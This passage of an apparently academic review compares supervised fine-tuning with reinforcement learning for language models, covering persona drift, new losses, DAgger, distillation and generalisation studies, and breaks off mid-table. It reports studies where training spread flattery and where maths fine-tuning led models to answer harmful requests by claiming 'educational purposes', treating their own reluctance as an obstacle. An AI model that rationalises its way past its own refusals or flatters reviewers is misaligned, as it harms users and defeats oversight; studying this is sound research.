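Language models playing therapy patients often recover after a turn or two, moving from depression to cheerfulness as soon as the therapist offers advice. This drift may have little to do with imitation. RL from human feedback rewards assistants for being helpful and pleasant, which conflicts with playing someone who is miserable or difficult. The model may be returning to a disposition that earlier training made too strong. If so, it fails to stay in character because that underlying disposition is consistent.

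### Fine-tuning on the words of real speakers

SFT has done better when the demonstrations came from the people being imitated. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) collected transcripts of hearings at the District of Columbia's appeals court, school board meetings in Virginia and council meetings in New Zealand. They fine-tuned three large models to predict what particular judges and officials said next, then had the models simulate whole meetings. They compared the results with those from the same models given only a detailed prompt about each speaker.

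To measure drift, they trained a classifier to tell the real speakers apart and applied it to the first and last tenths of each simulation. Between the two, the share of lines it attributed to the right speaker changed by an average of 0.128 with prompting alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning, over 18 comparisons. Drift was smaller after fine-tuning in 12 of them. Because the classifier learned from real transcripts, the result does not depend on a chatbot's judgment of consistency.

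In many simulations, the fine-tuned models became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. If exposure bias were steadily pulling them away from their training data, they should have become harder to recognise. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the opening of a simulation was the unfamiliar part, because the training examples nearly always included some preceding dialogue. As the model's own text accumulated, its input looked more like those examples.

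The results varied widely around the average, though. Four of the 18 comparisons, all using the court hearings, had very large drift with prompting alone, between 0.30 and 0.45. Without those four, the average drift is about 0.06 before fine-tuning and 0.07 after. For two of the three models, the fine-tuned version changed more than the prompted one on a second measure, the share of lines that could pass for the target speaker's. SFT seems to have prevented some severe failures without making speakers steadier in general.

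The simulations were also less demanding than their length suggests. The models' input included only the prompt and the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting, perhaps 700 or 800 words. A model could therefore sound like the same person for hours without any record of what that person had said earlier in the meeting. The simulations are a fair test of whether SFT can store a manner of speaking in a model's parameters, but they reveal little about whether the model keeps track of its commitments.

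The paper also used GPT-5 to judge whether each simulated official voted in line with their earlier arguments, which comes closer to measuring preferences. Fine-tuning made the models sound more like particular officials, but it did not reliably make their votes more consistent with their arguments. When the transcripts included labels for what each speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion, agreement between arguments and votes fell for all three models after fine-tuning, for example from 0.93 to 0.74 for Llama. These estimates are imprecise, and GPT-5's verdicts matched the majority of human raters only 71% of the time. The short window may also have cut off the earlier arguments before the vote.

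### What the training conversations contain

Some failures in conversation happen too early for a long context to be the cause. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six tasks. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so splitting the instructions did little harm by itself.

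The models tended to attempt an answer before they had all the information, then build on it even when later turns undermined it. This resembles the compounding error that critics of imitation predict, but reasoning models with extensive RL had the same problem. Much RL at the time, like much SFT, used problems stated in full in one message, which rewards answering immediately and gives a model little practice at waiting or starting again.

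If single-turn data is part of the problem, supervised fine-tuning on better conversations should help. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested this with *ConsistentChat*, a set of about 15,000 synthetic dialogues. They assigned each dialogue one of nine patterns of user intent, then planned the whole sequence of user questions before generating the replies. This kept later turns connected to earlier ones. Models fine-tuned on these dialogues scored 20% to 30% higher for consistency than models fine-tuned on existing instruction sets.

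All of that improvement came from SFT with the usual loss and teacher forcing, so teacher forcing cannot have been the only thing limiting the models. Interactive training might improve them further.

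## Whether the fault lies in the training loss or in the fixed data

ConsistentChat improved models by changing the training conversations without changing the loss. Sceptics usually object both that the loss rewards copying every token of a demonstration and that the demonstrations never contain the model's own mistakes. Experiments that change either the loss or the data while holding the other fixed can help separate these objections. Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming, where answers are easy to check, so they provide only indirect evidence about preferences.

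### A new loss on the same demonstrations

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, changed only the loss. They begin by rewriting the SFT gradient as if it came from RL. If $y^*$ is the demonstration, then

$$\nabla L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

On this reading, SFT is RL with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, divided by the probability of the reply. Wu and colleagues blame the division for poor generalisation, because it gives enormous weight to replies that the model finds improbable. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability $p_t$:

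$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. Under the usual loss, the gradient on a demonstrated token's output score has size $1-p$, and DFT reduces it to $p(1-p)$. For a token with probability 0.9, the gradient shrinks only from 0.1 to 0.09, but for one with probability 0.01 it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01.

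Wu and colleagues trained five models on worked maths solutions, and all five improved more with DFT than with ordinary SFT. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they also tried using the model's own solutions as data. Before training the model, they had it attempt 100,000 questions four times each, and they kept the roughly 140,000 correct solutions. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks. The model's average before training was 15.9.

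| Training data | Usual loss | DFT loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed solutions from a public dataset | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| The model's own correct solutions | 24.0 | 35.4 |

Changing the loss added 11 to 14 points and changing the data added 4 to 6, so the loss was the bigger problem in this experiment. The best combination also beat two standard RL algorithms, which scored 28.7 and 32.0. The comparison with ordinary SFT somewhat favours DFT, however, because the models answered at a sampling temperature of 1, which lowers the score of a model that spreads its probability widely. A lower temperature might have given the ordinary SFT model some of the same benefit without a change to the loss.

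The RL derivation is a weak explanation for these results. It gives a reply with a probability of 0.001 a weight of 1,000, but the model would sample that reply only once in 1,000 attempts, so the large weight and the rarity cancel out. SFT doesn't sample replies from the model, and its gradient on a token's logit can't exceed 1. The derivation also calls for weighting whole replies by their probability. When Wu and colleagues tried that, the score stayed at 15.8, because whole replies are so improbable that almost no training signal remained.

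Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a simpler explanation in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They kept the usual loss but ignored every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. On the same Qwen model, that raised the average score from 17.0 to 32.0, while a loss essentially equivalent to DFT reached 32.8. The improvement therefore comes mostly from not learning the improbable tokens. In a worked solution, many of these probably reflect only how one author happened to phrase it. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

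DFT gives easy tokens a larger share of the training signal than the usual loss does, and it works better in mathematics. This counts somewhat against Shen and colleagues' worry that easy tokens overwhelm the decisive ones.

It doesn't work better everywhere. Li and colleagues studied a family of losses,

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which becomes the usual log loss as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and is equivalent to DFT at $\alpha = 1$. Larger values of $\alpha$ defer more to what the model already believes. They found that the best choice depends on how well the model predicts the demonstrations before any fine-tuning:

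- On mathematics, where the average token probability was about 0.8, losses that defer to the model did best.
- On medical reasoning, at about 0.5, there was little difference.
- On puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters, at about 0.01, the usual log loss did best.

Wu and colleagues found the same reversal on factual questions. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

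The choice of loss affects which preferences a model learns. If three in ten demonstrations flatter the user and the rest are frank, log loss trains the model to flatter at that same rate. DFT instead maximises $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of being frank. This is largest at $p = 1$, so DFT pushes the model towards the majority behaviour, much as a low sampling temperature does.

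DFT is also slow to teach behaviour to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the ruinous lease, the model gives the correct "No" a probability of only 0.01. Under the usual loss, that token affects the update about ten times as strongly as a routine token with a probability of 0.9. Under DFT, it has about a ninth of the routine token's effect. A developer might therefore prefer DFT for strengthening a disposition the model already has, but ordinary SFT would probably work better for instilling a new one.

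### The usual loss on the student's own states

DAgger, the older remedy from robotics, keeps the same loss and asks the expert what to do in states that the learner reaches. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied it to agents that fix bugs in real software. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. At every turn, either the teacher's or the student's action is chosen at random and carried out, with the student's chosen more often in later rounds. In both cases, the student trains on the teacher's action.

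In one variant, the student acts alone up to a randomly chosen turn, and then the teacher finishes the task. The table shows the percentage of 466 bugs from SWE-bench Verified that each agent fixed. This benchmark runs a project's own tests on the agent's patch.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| RL (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
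| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat SFT by 4.4 points with the smaller student and 6.4 with the larger, or about 20 and 30 more bugs fixed. These gains support the critics of fixed data. But ordinary SFT on fixed demonstrations produced more than 70% of the total improvement over the untrained models, even though the tasks took many turns.

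Much of what SFT taught the 4B model was to submit a patch at all. The model submitted one for only 52% of the bugs before SFT and for 98% after. DAgger left that rate unchanged but made the patches better. Of the submitted patches that failed, 20% had syntax or runtime errors after SFT, compared with 16% after DAgger.

Li and colleagues also compared the students' predictions with the teacher's on text the students had written. With SFT, the average divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. One would expect this if a student trained only on the teacher's runs eventually fits them at the expense of other situations.

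The experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of the data, because the SFT student learned only from runs that passed the tests, while DAgger also used the teacher's advice on runs that failed. The comparison with RL is weaker still. The RL students trained on 293 bugs, chosen for moderate difficulty, while the others trained on 2,338. RL also gave each attempt a single score for success or failure, so a weak student that nearly always failed had little to learn from.

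### When the teacher is out of its depth

On-policy distillation, the fourth method in the table, has the student write everything. The teacher then gives its own probabilities for each next token in the student's text, and training reduces the KL divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's:

$$\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{student}}$$

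Suppose the student is about to advise on the lease and gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at that token is about 0.83, mostly because the student gives "Yes" too much probability. The student therefore learns which answers to avoid as well as which to give, without anyone designing a reward. Unlike DAgger, which changes only the data, on-policy distillation also changes the loss.

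It also relies on the teacher to give good advice about text that the teacher would never have written. Imagine that a weak student has spent ten turns defining the wrong variables and misreading its own output. The teacher is a language model too, and may simply continue the muddle. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this the prefix trap, a prefix being the history that comes before a given turn. They bound the difference between the ideal training objective and the practical one by

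$$\sum_{t}\Bigl[\,2B\cdot \text{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \epsilon_t(\rho_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $d_t$ is the distribution of histories that the student produces by turn $t$, $\rho_t$ is the distribution it trains on, and TV is the total variation distance between them. $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon_t$ is the error from trusting the teacher on the training histories. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero but can increase the second, while training on the teacher's histories can reduce the second term but increase the first.

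The compromise reuses the teacher's recorded runs. The student starts at some turn in a run, writes only that turn itself, and learns from the teacher's probabilities for what it wrote. The method chooses early turns more often because the student's histories still resemble the teacher's at that stage. Each turn is 0.6 times as likely to be chosen as the one before, so in a long run the first three turns account for about 78% of the training.

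The table shows average scores for a 4-billion-parameter student on maths problems that it could solve with a Python tool. It scored 45.0 after a brief initial round of SFT.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | SFT on its runs | On-policy distillation | Replayed histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 55.5 | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| 8B | 49.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| 30B | 62.7 | not reported | 51.1 | 52.5 |

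The 30B teacher was the strongest, but its student did worse than the student of the 4B teacher. That is consistent with the prefix trap, since the 30B teacher presumably resembled the student less. On search tasks, where Liao and colleagues judge that the teachers stayed reliable, replayed histories and full on-policy distillation scored within 0.1 points of each other. Replay was also at least four times as fast, because the student ran no tools during training.

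These results complicate the case against fixed data. In the replay method, every earlier turn comes from the teacher, just as in SFT, yet the student scored about 9 to 11 points higher than with SFT. The student never practiced recovering from its own earlier turns, so such practice can't explain the gain. The gain could come from practice within the current turn, which may run to many tokens, or from seeing the teacher's full probabilities instead of one chosen token. The training settings also differed, with a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT.

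### Rollouts without an outside reward

DAgger and distillation need a teacher that can answer new questions. Two other methods train a model on its own rollouts using only the demonstrations and a pretrained model.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, compare rollouts with demonstrations by their meaning instead of their exact words. They pass each text through a frozen copy of the original model and record its internal activity at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network. These numbers form a list of features, $\phi$. The feature-matching loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's completions $\hat{y}$ and those of the real completions $y$:

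$$L_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\Bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(c,\hat{y})] - \mathbb{E}_{y}[\phi(c,y)]\,\Bigr\|^2$$

where $c$ is the text so far. If a demonstration says "couch" and the model writes "sofa", the usual loss gives it no credit for the synonym, but the features of the two sentences should be close. This goes some way towards answering the complaint that SFT penalises good paraphrases.

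For a 1.5-billion-parameter model after SFT, a measured version of this loss rose steadily with the length of the completion. This rise doesn't by itself show drift. As Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge, the curve would rise even for a perfect model, because the measurement compares the model's average with a single real completion, and real completions vary more as they get longer. Comparing training methods at the same length is more informative.

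Energy-based fine-tuning reduces the loss directly. The model starts from many points in a real text and writes several continuations of only 8 tokens each. A continuation earns a higher reward for resembling the real text and a lower one for resembling the model's other continuations, which discourages the model from writing the same thing every time. In practice, training also includes the usual next-token loss.

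On programming and translation, energy-based fine-tuning outperformed SFT and roughly matched RL that used a correctness check. It also had the lowest feature-matching loss at every length tested, and its advantage grew with length. RL raised that loss above its level before training. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that SFT on Python made the model worse at other programming languages, while energy-based fine-tuning on Python made it better at them.

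Eight tokens is about six words, so training never exposed the model to the distant consequences of a mistake. Its better long outputs must have come from something more local, such as avoiding small errors or getting back on course immediately. Another result also suggests that the next-token loss has a reasonable target. Energy-based fine-tuning predicted held-out text better than SFT did, even when measured by the next-token loss that SFT minimises. The two losses have the same ideal solution, which is to match the demonstrators exactly, so SFT evidently fell short of that solution on new text. Because feature matching has the same ideal solution, it would also reproduce the demonstrators' flattery.

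Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, took the reward from SFT itself. They fine-tune a model on demonstrations, then score any reply by how much more probable SFT has made it:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)}$$

The model then trains with PPO on its own replies to additional prompts, for which nobody has to write answers. Mistral-7B's average score on tests of instruction following, mathematics, science questions and chat rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4 after PPO. Extending SFT from two passes through the data to six lowered the average to 24.2, so the improvement did not come from more training alone.

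The reward works by exaggeration. PPO usually includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the SFT model. With that penalty, the ideal solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

which continues in the direction that SFT moved the model. If SFT raised the probability of a frank answer from 50% to 70%, then with $\lambda = 0.5$, one of the values that Zhang and colleagues used, the ideal solution is frank about 93% of the time. The model would hold the trait more firmly than its demonstrators did. Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies to faults. If a model flattered 10% of the time and SFT on imperfect demonstrations raised that to 30%, the ideal solution would flatter about 86% of the time. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal, but a developer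 would want to check the demonstrations carefully first.

### Fixed and live conversations

In a conversation, the user's replies depend partly on what the model has said. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, compared training on recorded conversation histories with training in live conversations with a simulated user. Both versions used RL, so the comparison concerns the data, not SFT's loss.

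They prove a bound that, like Ross and Bagnell's, can grow with the square of the length. If the model's policy departs from the one in the recordings by $\varepsilon_i$ at turn $i$, and a turn can earn or lose at most $R$, then over $H$ turns the difference in total reward is at most

$$R\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

A second bound has the same form, but it uses the simulated user's departures from a real user instead of the model's departures. Live practice therefore replaces one source of error with another.

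The experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model show both effects. The table gives accuracy for maths problems discussed over several turns and BLEU scores for edited documents. BLEU measures word overlap with a target text.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Document editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| RL on recorded histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| RL with a prompted simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
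| RL with a fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Live practice with a simulated user helped with mathematics, but when the simulator was only prompted, the model became worse at editing documents than it had been before training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simulated users who accept bad edits or give away the answer. Fine-tuning the simulator fixed the problem, but in editing, practice with it beat training on recorded histories by less than the variation between runs.

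The better simulator was trained with ordinary SFT on fixed conversations, so the most successful interactive training in the study depended on SFT to produce a simulated user that would stick to a goal and reject poor work. The study describes the simulator as matching human behaviour, but the simulator learned from conversations in which a much larger language model played the user. The study leaves open how well the trained assistant would do with real people.

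### Why practice helps when it adds no information

Having a model generate text and scoring that text with a reward learned from existing data adds no new information about what people want. In principle, the model should be able to learn as much from the data directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards, and optimisation is perfect, then training a reward model and running RL gives the same result as fitting the language model to the data directly.

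They also prove that SFT has the same average gradient as the simplest version of one method proposed to supply the missing contrast. The method treats the demonstration as the good answer and the model's own sample as the bad one. The samples contribute nothing on average because the model's probabilities always sum to 1, so lowering the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it has no net effect. Contrast helps only if something distinguishes the model's better attempts from its worse ones.

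In practice, learning a reward model first still works better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts using pairs of summaries that people had compared. One version applied DPO directly to the pairs. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, generated 25 summaries of each post with the language model, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. In evaluations by GPT-4o, the second version's summaries were rated better more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes. Extra training steps did not explain the difference, and nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second version barely improved its results.

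Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A learner needs fewer examples to find a simple rule for scoring summaries than to learn how to write them, and RL then trains the model to write summaries that score well under that rule. If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this. With two-word summaries, the gain fell to at most about 1 point. The gain disappeared when the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, since anyone who knew enough to calculate that score could copy the reference.

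The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one task and small models. A two-word summary also leaves less room for improvement of any kind. The argument doesn't cover DAgger or on-policy distillation, in which the teacher supplies new information about every state the student reaches.

If the explanation is right, it should apply to many preferences. For example, "Tell customers about faults" is a short rule, and checking whether a reply follows it is much easier than finding the right words for every product and customer. A model could learn the rule from relatively few demonstrations and then practise following it. But the rule would still come from the same demonstrations. If they fit both honesty and a wish for the reviewer's approval, practice could make the model better at either one.

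## How well supervised fine-tuning transfers to new tasks compared with reinforcement learning

If practice through RL makes a model better at following a rule, it should also help the model apply the rule in situations the demonstrations never covered. Researchers have debated a similar claim, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", since early 2025.

The experiments behind the slogan test skills such as arithmetic, navigation and coding, not values. Some of their lessons should carry over to values. If a model ignores an instruction that never varied in training, a model trained on honest replies could likewise ignore a relevant circumstance that never varied. The ranking of the two methods is less likely to carry over, because in most of these experiments a program checks the answers, so RL gets a reward that is almost always right. Nobody has such a program for honesty, and RL against a flawed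 measure could spread the flaws.

### What preference training added

The comparison goes back to the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, then used people's comparisons of model outputs as the reward for RL. Labellers preferred the outputs after RL to those after SFT alone, though the SFT models made things up less often. The test requests were much like the training requests, so these results concern quality more than transfer.

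Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested transfer directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Models trained with RL from human feedback did better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, also says that RLHF models generalise well but produce less varied output, and adds that their probabilities may become less accurate estimates of how often they are right.

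RL reduces variety because its objective favours the highest-scoring answer over a spread of good ones. Suppose two good replies are equally likely after SFT, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With a penalty of strength 0.05 for moving away from the SFT model, the ideal solution produces the higher-scoring reply about 55 times as often as the other ($e^{0.2/0.05}$). This is a real drawback in creative writing, but it matters less for a disposition such as telling customers about faults, which the model is supposed to do every time.

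### The card game and the navigation task

The slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model gets four cards and has to combine their values into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

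They also changed what the model saw. They trained it on black suits and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it on routes in other cities. The table gives scores under the changed conditions, in percent. The scores are for solved hands in the card-game rows, correct steps in the rows for new direction words, and an existing benchmark in the last row.

| Task and change | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
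|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game in images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

With equal computation, RL improved all the scores and SFT lowered them. The RL gains varied widely. In the card game with new values, the claim that "RL generalizes" refers to a rise of 3 or 4 points from a low base.

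Random guessing would have scored much higher than 1.3%, because there are only a few relative directions to choose from. The model had probably kept naming compass directions, as Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models kept using the old words for moves, and it may still have been able to work out the correct turn.

Each comparison started from a model that had already had some SFT, so it tested more SFT against a switch to RL. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the original Llama model on the card game, every run failed because the model rambled and the checking program could not find an answer to score. RL also failed to fix a checkpoint that had had too much SFT.

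Some of the RL gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. When Chu and colleagues allowed ten checks, performance in the text card game under the new rule rose by about 6 points, compared with about half a point with a single check. The RL-trained model may have learned to use feedback more than it learned arithmetic that still works when the rules change. That would be useful in an agent, but it wouldn't help with a decision that has to be right the first time.

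### Transfer from mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this dispute on more realistic tasks. They compared more than 20 existing models and found that those trained with RL on maths usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often lost some. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, using each method to train Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems. They trained the SFT version on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, including its reasoning, and the RL version with rewards based only on the right answers.

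| Average score | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

SFT on mathematics transferred to other reasoning, though most of that gain came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. The SFT model's coding score fell. The largest losses were in the last row of the table, and part of them seems to be another failure to answer in the right form. On HaluEval, which asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a text contains made-up content, the SFT model scored 2.3%, while guessing would score about 50%. The base model also scored only 35.7%, so the scoring may have been strict about format for all the models.

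Huan and colleagues also had each trained model write a reply, then counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. For a request to write a resignation email, the RL model's reply had 14 such tokens and the SFT model's had 158, many of them words like "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT model had learned to deliberate even when a request didn't need it.

### Staying close to the starting model

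*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation for results like these. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, a model forgets more of its old abilities the further its output distribution moves while it learns a new task, and RL moves the distribution less because it trains the model on its own outputs. Huan and colleagues' measurements on prompts that test instruction following fit this explanation, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on solutions without reasoning.

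The source of the training answers affects how far a model moves from its original behavior. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. The closest model that always succeeds keeps the two methods in proportion, using A 75% of the time and B 25%, and its KL divergence from the original is $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. If the demonstrations use only method B, SFT pushes the model toward using only B, which also solves the problem every time but has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. RL can reinforce only what the model already does, so it tends to end up nearer the first solution.

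By this reasoning, SFT on the model's own correct answers could stay just as close to the original model. The advantage comes from the data at least as much as from RL. Staying close is also a drawback when the goal is to change a model's character, because it preserves unwanted tendencies, such as flattery, along with competence.

### Varied rules and worked reasoning

Lin and colleagues replied to Chu and colleagues by changing the demonstrations and keeping the ordinary loss. Besides Sokoban, they used the card game and changed its data in two ways. One change was to vary the rule, so that a jack might count as 7 in one example and 8 in another, but the prompt always stated its value. The other was to replace bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows success rates (%) for Llama-3.1-8B.

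| Training | Original rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT, varied rules, answers only | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, one rule, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT, varied rules, worked reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

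Varying the rule taught the model to read the rule, but it barely helped with values above 10, the change that Chu and colleagues had tested. Worked reasoning produced most of the improvement on those values. With both varied rules and worked reasoning, SFT beat RL on everything except the five-card game. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did slightly better with SFT even on that game.

In Sokoban, Qwen needed both reasoning and varied instructions in its training data. When the instructions used arbitrary symbols for the moves, it solved 22% of puzzles after training on reasoning alone and all of them after training on both. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and a second box, it solved 40% after training on both, compared with 10% after RL.

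The RL results may understate what RL can do. The Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of the Sokoban puzzles of the type it had trained on, compared with 99% for the best SFT model, so something had gone wrong in training before transfer was tested. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the test conditions, which inflates every method's scores. But their results refute the claim that a model trained with SFT cannot learn to follow a changed rule.

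They also tested whether staying close to the starting model helps, by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from it. The penalty helped when instructions changed, but less than varied prompts did, and it could slightly reduce performance on the original task and on harder ones. Distance from the starting model is therefore at best part of the explanation. A model can stay close to its starting point and still learn to ignore the part of the prompt that never changes.

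Applying what worked in the card game to a preference such as candour would mean using a different customer in each demonstration and explaining each time why the assistant should disclose the fault.

### Training length, solution quality and model strength

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, took the base model that Huan and colleagues had used and fine-tuned it on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the results were much as before, with large gains in mathematics, small ones in coding and science, and losses in following instructions. When they continued training for eight passes, many of the scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

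Early in training, the model wrote very long responses and kept exploring unproductive ideas. Its responses got shorter as its accuracy recovered. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model picks up the look of careful reasoning before it learns to reason carefully. An experimenter who stopped training before accuracy recovered would see the imitation and miss the later improvement.

But short training can't explain all of Huan and colleagues' losses. In one of Ren and colleagues' runs, a model trained for a single pass through the data still scored 75.2% on HaluEval, compared with 2.3% for Huan and colleagues' SFT model. A difference in how the two teams prompted the models or scored the answers seems a more likely cause.

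The content of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows scores for the 14-billion-parameter model after eight passes through different datasets of about the same size.

| Demonstrations | Competition maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
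| Final solutions by Qwen3-32B, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same solutions with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Full reasoning about a number game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human solutions, which came from a dataset common in earlier studies of SFT, made the model worse at everything in the table. The number game only involves combining given numbers to reach a target, yet training on it improved coding and science. The model must have carried over a procedure, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. This is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT copies only surface form.

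Smaller models improved less from the same data. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on almost every task, while one with 1.7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, and kept writing very long answers. So SFT's failure to generalise in a small or old model is only weak evidence that it would fail in a large, current one.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same problems, with the same number of parameter updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results on other abilities were mixed. They decline to call this a general advantage, partly because the two methods used different amounts of total computation.

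One of their results does concern conduct. After training on mathematics with full reasoning, the models complied with many more harmful requests. The base model often refused in one sentence, while the trained model would begin with a warning, justify answering by saying the information was "for educational purposes", and then provide it. This kind of justification appeared in 67% of the trained model's responses, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% in the base model.

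None of the demonstrations contained a harmful request. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist until it found a way past an obstacle, and that it treated its own reluctance as an obstacle. If so, SFT had generalized a disposition far beyond its examples, as its defenders say it can, but nobody had chosen to teach that disposition.

### Matching the amount of data

SFT and RL experiments often use the same questions but very different numbers of answers per question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths questions. In RL, the model attempted each question eight times, while typical SFT data supplies one correct solution. They tested the trained models on twelve sets of questions in science, planning, common sense and other subjects outside maths.

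| Training | Average on general reasoning |
|---|---|
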